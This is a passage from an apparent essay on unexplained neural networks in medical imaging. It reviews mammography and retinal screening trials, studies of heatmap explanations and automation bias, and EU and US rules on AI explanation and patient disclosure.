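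Nobody needed to know how Transpara arrived at its scores to get these results. However, the trial tested the software together with radiologists, who read every examination and had the software's help in finding suspicious areas. The trial did not measure how much of the benefit came from that help and how much from the scores.

Three other prospective studies found similar gains in detection. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study at 12 German sites that used a product from the company Vara, which combines several CNNs. AITIC, a Spanish study summarised by cancer.fr (2026), used Transpara. GEMINI tested the product Mia in Scotland and is reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip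 and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Women | What the network did | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with it | Change in recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 461,818 | Tagged some examinations as normal, and warned radiologists who had passed a suspicious one | 5.7 and 6.7 | 2.5% fewer |
| AITIC | 31,301 | Removed low-risk examinations from human reading | 6.3 and 7.3 | 14.8% more |
| GEMINI | 10,889 | Flagged cases that radiologists had passed, and in a simulation replaced some second readings | 9.7 and 10.7 | 0.8% fewer |

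PRAIM is the largest of these studies, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for cases it had already tagged as normal. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.0 cancers per 1,000 without the network and 6.4 with it. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for how radiologists used the viewer by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, which widened the gap to one cancer per 1,000. Their checks supported this correction, which a randomised trial would not have needed. Much of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that does not always become dangerous.

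PRAIM also recorded what happened when the network and the radiologists disagreed. The network's warning appeared 2,233 times after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted the warning 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women had cancer when radiologists rejected the warning. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the network had tagged as normal. If the network had dismissed those examinations without a human reading, as in AITIC, screening would have missed all 20.

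Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% in the AITIC study, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of the examinations went unread by radiologists. Recalls increased, and the study could not show that the increase stayed within its acceptable limit. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian study that used old images to estimate the effect of a similar policy. If an AI system read each examination first and passed only high-risk ones to a radiologist, human reading could fall by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would be missed.

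In GEMINI, reviewers looked again at 1,345 cases that the network had flagged but routine readers had not recalled. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag was that nothing notable had changed since the woman's last mammogram. They could make that judgement because the software marked a region to examine. Such a mark can help an expert even if it doesn't faithfully represent the network's calculation.

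### When conditions change between studies

GEMINI also had ordinary practical problems. A session timeout in old software kept 29% of the women's images from reaching the network, which could not process about a tenth of the rest. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the network beforehand, but there was no time. Without recalibration, it flagged 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site.

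On 115,973 old mammograms from the National Health Service (NHS), Google's mammography system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the team ran the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, they had to reset its thresholds because the images differed too much from the old ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools results for networks reading alone and estimates an average AUC of 0.89, with a new study's result likely to fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. It recommends that every programme validate a network locally.

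Even the same product changes between versions. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version looks like an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is not using quite the same network that the trial tested.

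England has begun a trial, called EDITH, that should answer some of these questions. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will randomise each day's clinic to double reading, to AI as the second reader, or to AI that decides whether one or two people read the images. Each centre will be assigned one of several companies' tools at random. The researchers will count an arm as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will also record how often the AI fails to read an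 image, and compare results by age, ethnicity and breast density. The main analysis will come before interval cancers can be counted, which will take at least three more years.

In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers also used a network to choose women for a further test, selecting those it rated as high-risk even though their mammograms looked normal to radiologists. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among these women, those who had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. A heatmap would have helped little, because the radiologists had already looked and found nothing. The MRI scan provided a check that didn't depend on the network, but we can't tell from this comparison whether another way of choosing the women would have worked as well.

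### Eye screening without a clinician

In all these studies except AITIC, a radiologist read every mammogram. In autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy, staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a clinician checking the images first.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the first such system, IDx-DR, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the software could give a result for 96.1% of patients. At these rates, testing 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease would produce 87 correct referrals, 13 missed cases and about 84 unnecessary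 referrals.

IDx-DR is less opaque than a single network that maps pixels directly to a diagnosis. Separate detectors, many of them CNNs, detect recognised signs such as haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs. The design resembles a concept bottleneck, although nobody can explain how the CNNs recognise these signs.

Results outside the pivotal trial have varied widely. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven automated systems, whose makers they did not identify, on 311,604 retinal images from American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The least sensitive system would have missed almost half of the patients who needed a referral. Poor photographs are another problem. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that Google's system, used in Thai clinics, rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

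The alternative to an imperfect network is often no examination at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous examination during a routine visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. For most of these patients, who would not have kept a specialist appointment, a network that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement. Holm's argument for using a black box when it gives the best results available applies here, but it depends on the local alternative as much as on the network.

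### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Heatmaps are the explanations clinicians are most likely to see. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The researchers measured how much each heatmap overlapped the outlines and whether its brightest point fell inside them.

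Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located abnormalities significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be less accurate when the network was less confident, so they are likely to be less useful in the cases where doctors most need help.

The benchmark is good evidence against using these maps to find disease, but like the earlier localisation tests, it can't show whether a map failed because it was inaccurate or because the network relied on something other than the disease. Later researchers have more often measured what clinicians do when they see an explanation.

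### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known case against showing heatmap explanations to clinicians in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They first point out that a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. If a network diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights part of one lung, the doctor has to guess what the network used there, and will naturally guess a cloudy patch that looks like pneumonia.

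If a heat map highlights the right place, the doctor may assume a reason for the diagnosis and trust it more. If the map highlights the wrong place, the doctor is no better off, because the diagnosis could still be right and the map wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. They still think developers can use these methods to look for faults across many images, but they recommend that hospitals rely on thorough validation instead of explanations.

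The failed randomisation tests support their premise. Lipton had made a similar complaint to Undark, saying that people look at "the pretty pictures" and pick the one that matches what they wanted to see.

Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but takes this as a reason to build interpretable networks. Hatherley and colleagues point out that validating the network is not enough, because patients benefit only if clinicians act sensibly on its output. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay, also speaking to Undark, expected researchers to learn which explanations are convincing once hospitals used them, and thought people could then help check a network's predictions. But an explanation can convince people even when the network is wrong. If Barzilay is right, explanations should help clinicians reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, which experiments can test.

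### Brain scans with and without annotations

In one of the more favourable experiments, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The advice was right in 80% of cases. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (October 2026) reported the experiment's publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version.

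When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. For a clinician who would be right 80% of the time unaided, that would mean about 88%. The 1.84 ratio combines the effect of the advice with that of the annotations. Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations themselves made people less likely to reject correct advice, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time.

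Gaube and colleagues also found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because 40 of the 50 pieces of advice were correct. If clinicians reject 15% of the correct advice and accept 40% of the wrong advice, they wrongly reject six pieces and wrongly accept four, even though they are much worse at spotting wrong advice. If the network were right only half the time, the same rates would produce about four wrong rejections and ten wrong acceptances. A hospital whose network has deteriorated should therefore worry more about over-reliance than this experiment suggests.

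### When the network is wrong

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a larger experiment that deliberately included bad networks. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as the cause. They judged two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, and half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one with a built-in bias, such as predicting heart failure whenever the patient was obese. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

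| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not make the biased advice more harmful, contrary to a strong version of the false-reassurance argument, but they did not protect against it either. The difference of about two points in the second row was not statistically significant, even though some of the biased model's maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. This result counts against the hope that doctors will notice a shortcut by looking at the map.

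The kind of explanation makes some difference to how often physicians accept correct AI advice. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant region marked on the patient's image, and others saw similar images from earlier patients, an approach close to ProtoPNet's. When the advice was right, the physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, and neither kind of explanation helped many of them reject it.

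Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a network's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on prototypes reduced it further, to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the effects of explanations in diagnosing skin disease also depended on users' expertise.

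People can follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

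Some remedies change when or how the advice appears. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues showed warnings only after a radiologist had made a decision, partly to limit over-reliance. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends the same order for trainees, so that they learn to compare their reasoning with the machine's, and also recommends that they study cases in which it failed. Another idea is to tell radiologists how reliable each reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that does this for mammograms. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of its "no cancer" answers were right. In ordinary screening, calling every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time, so the images must have included an unusually high share of cancers. A direct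 test of the idea would compare how often radiologists accept wrong advice with and without the reliability information.

### Rare failures

A trial measures averages over the patients it includes, and even a very large trial includes few patients with any unusual condition. A network might, for example, always miss a type of tumour that makes up one in 400 breast cancers. The women in MASAI's AI group had roughly 420 cancers, counting those found between screenings, so about one would have been of this type. In EDITH, each arm of 220,000 women might have around 2,000 cancers, including about five of this type. Missing all five would lower the network's sensitivity by only a quarter of a percentage point, and no analysis would distinguish that from chance.

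The same problem affects results for small groups of patients. If a network finds 16 of 20 cancers in a minority group, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The network could therefore be missing anywhere from about 6% to 44% of cancers in these patients.

A network repeats its mistake at every hospital that installs it, whereas a radiologist's mistake affects only their own patients, and two radiologists are unlikely to have exactly the same blind spots. EDITH uses several companies' tools, which should make a network's fault easier to notice unless the tools share it.

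Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told Undark that the bigger worry about black boxes was their rates of false positives and false negatives over time. Tracking these rates across a whole country would eventually produce enough cases to reveal a fault that a trial was too small to detect. This monitoring works best where the people running the programme learn of patients' later diagnoses, as they do for interval cancers. Even then, the results come two or three years after the network cleared the patient.

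## What laws and regulators require of unexplained models

A hospital in the European Union or the United States may use a network whose decisions nobody can explain, as long as its developer has shown that it is safe and performs well enough for its purpose. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but whether it applies depends on how much of the decision a human makes. It usually does not apply when a radiologist reads every image.

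### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation that makes such decisions must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether this required organisations to give reasons for individual decisions, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding on its own.

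The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, which indicated that her credit was very good.

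The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation", because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had "actually applied", in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

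The judges did not consider how an image network could meet this standard. A lender can tell an applicant that earning another €300 a month would have changed the answer. For a photograph, the smallest change that alters the answer may be an imperceptible adjustment to thousands of pixels, and an accurate description of it would be useless to the person. A heatmap is easier to understand, but one made by guided backpropagation would hardly describe the procedure actually applied, since it can look much the same whichever class it is meant to explain. Replacing part of a scan with healthy-looking tissue probably comes closest to what the judges suggested, because a doctor could then say that the software would not have flagged the scan without a particular shadow.

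A company does not necessarily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract (law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

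### The AI Act and its delayed dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves and classifies most AI medical devices as high-risk. The main rules for these devices do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Mammography network |
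|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Developers and hospitals support their staff in learning about AI | Applies now |
| Article 13 | Developers make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Developers design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output or stop it | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Hospitals follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it | From 2 August 2028 |
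| Article 86 | Organisations explain the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision | Does not apply |

Article 13 does not clearly require anyone to explain individual outputs. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". In one sense, a radiologist can interpret a score of 10 by knowing how often that score means cancer, without knowing why the network gave it, but a court could read "interpret" more strictly.

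Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Awareness may not help much, since even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes after a bad suggestion in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

A developer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the 2028 date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers will have to decide whether an update such as the one from Transpara 1.7 to 2.1 is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

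Article 86 contains the Act's own right to an explanation, but only for uses listed in Annex III, such as certain decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. Medical devices are in a different annex. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right also applies only where no other EU law provides it, so AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, regards it as secondary to the GDPR right. The page on *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, which the July amendment did not change. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now start only on 2 December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on the right before then.

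The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device regulations the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

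Until then, developers must satisfy the existing device regulations, which require them to show with clinical data that a product is safe and performs as intended. For software that informs a cancer diagnosis, an independent body checks this evidence before the product goes on sale. Developers must also keep collecting evidence after they start selling it. The regulations contain no general requirement to explain individual outputs.

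### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, though the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. At the end of 2025, 1,104 of the 1,451 devices on the list were for radiology.

*FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, an analysis on the FDA Law Blog, found that 96% of the 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices in an earlier count had 510(k) clearance. To get this clearance, a developer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which often doesn't require a trial measuring whether patients do better.

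A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, specifies the evidence required for software that helps radiologists find and diagnose suspicious lesions. The developer must describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations, and measure both how well the software performs alone and whether it improves its users' performance. The labelling must identify the intended patients and users, warn when the software may fail, and summarise the test results, including how they vary with factors such as the imaging equipment. A developer can meet these requirements without being able to explain why the network flagged a particular image.

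In its guidance, the FDA treats disclosure of a model's internal reasons as desirable but optional. In 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding guiding principles on transparency for machine learning devices. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic.

Developers who expect to retrain a network can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA described in final guidance issued in August 2025. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Faults are then easier to correct, but a hospital's network may gradually come to differ from the one in the published studies. The hospital then depends on the developer's tests, or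 its own, to know whether the new version is better.

The public has limited information about these tests. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the FDA says that listed devices have passed a "focused review" of their safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were suitably diverse. But the agency publishes summaries that omit most of what developers submit, Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. An audit of 691 devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes. When a figure is missing, a hospital choosing between two products cannot tell whether the developer never measured it or only the FDA has seen it.

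A system that relies on performance instead of explanation has a serious gap when hospitals can't see how many patients a model was tested on or which scanners the test covered. Those hospitals have neither an explanation nor the evidence that is supposed to replace it.

### One flagged mammogram under both systems

Suppose a hospital buys a network that flags suspicious mammograms. A radiologist reads every image, sees the flags and decides which women to recall for further tests.

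| | European Union, December 2026 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | Clinical evidence of safety and performance, to an independent assessor | Test results and a description of the algorithm, to the FDA |
| What the hospital must receive | Instructions covering intended use, performance and limitations | Labelling that covers the same subjects, with a summary of the tests |
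| What the hospital must tell every patient | That it uses her personal data, and for what purposes | Usually nothing about the network, though some states require it |
| What a patient can get by asking | Her personal data, probably including any score the hospital has stored | Her medical records |
| Who must be able to state why the network flagged the image | Nobody | Nobody |

The table includes the network's score because the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit profile as personal data that its subject can ask to see. A European patient could therefore learn that the network gave her mammogram 9 out of 10, but not why. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

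The answer under European law could change if the hospital relied more on the network. A hospital that routinely removed low-risk examinations from human reading, as in the AITIC study, would be deciding by computer alone that a woman needed no further tests. If a court agreed that this significantly affects her, which seems likely because a missed cancer can cause serious harm, she could demand an explanation of the result. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on health data, so the hospital would need either her explicit consent or a law that permits the practice for reasons of substantial public interest.

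Cases between these two are harder to classify. If radiologists recalled almost every woman the network flagged, a court might decide that they were drawing strongly on its output, as with the credit score. In the PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings, which looks much more like independent judgement. A hospital that records how often its radiologists disagree with the network would have useful evidence of how independently they decide.

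### What patients should be told

American law on informed consent leaves more room for dispute. Under *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to a treatment decision. Many states instead require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that doctors generally do not have to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. Cohen thought a duty to disclose was more plausible if the patient asked, or if the system was especially opaque, had an outsized role in the decision, or was meant to cut costs rather than improve health. A screening programme that used AI mainly to reduce radiologists' workload might meet the last condition.

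In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule that would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in the judgement. American courts already treat it as important to patients if a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside company reads a scan. Rodriguez argues that the same is true of a network that materially shapes a diagnosis, because patients have a right to know "who—or what—exercised authority over their care". The rule would not require doctors to explain the network, let patients refuse it or offer an alternative without AI.

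The proposal's great advantage is that hospitals could follow it immediately. Any hospital can find out whether it used a network, whereas a rule requiring faithful explanations would either ban most image networks or encourage hospitals to hand out unreliable heatmaps. Patients don't receive an account of a surgeon's thoughts either, but they still want to know who is operating. Deciding when AI becomes a meaningful participant is harder. If a network tags a mammogram as normal and the radiologist then reads it a little faster, the network has had an influence that is hard to measure.

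People who want reasons can reply that disclosure alone worries a patient without providing anything to check. If a dermatologist recommends removing a mole because its border is irregular, a second doctor can look at the border. If the only reason is that a network flagged the mole, the second doctor cannot tell whether the network was responding to the mole or to ink on the skin. An average accuracy figure would not expose that mistake, but the true reason would. The Court of Justice accepted essentially this argument for credit decisions, that a right to object is little use to someone who doesn't know what to object to.

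The lack of an explanation also matters when a patient sues over an injury. *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (2017) argues that decisions based on opaque algorithms differ in kind from earlier uses of medical data. The patient usually has to show that someone acted carelessly. If nobody can explain why a network missed a tumour, it is harder to establish whether the developer, the hospital that installed it or the radiologist who relied on it was at fault.

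The argument for requiring reasons is strongest where the network acts alone, because a radiologist who recalls a woman can usually point to something in the image that a second radiologist can check without knowing what the network used. The network's test results can also provide a different kind of reason. In PRAIM, a doctor could have told a woman that about one in five of the warnings that radiologists accepted had led to a cancer diagnosis. That would help her decide whether to have further tests, but it would not show whether the network was wrong in her case.

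Some patients may need to know more than that a network was involved in their care. Bridges (2024), in a Virginia Law Review article on pregnancy care, argues that doctors should disclose their reliance on AI that probably encodes racial inequities. This requires separate test results for different groups of patients, but not an explanation of the network's internal reasons. A Jotwell reviewer who had argued that medical AI probably needs no special consent found the argument persuasive enough to be "far less complacent".

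Others doubt that disclosure protects patients. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) rejects the usual arguments for a duty to disclose, and warns that disclosure could help those responsible for a badly used system avoid blame. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, published by Bioethics Today, gives the example of automatic sepsis warnings built into a hospital's records, which patients and doctors usually cannot opt out of. Telling patients about these warnings does not make them more accurate. The piece also quotes Cohen's view that the duty to disclose is probably strongest where a doctor lacks good grounds to believe the AI's recommendation. But a doctor who lacks such grounds should not rely on the recommendation, even if the patient has agreed to it.
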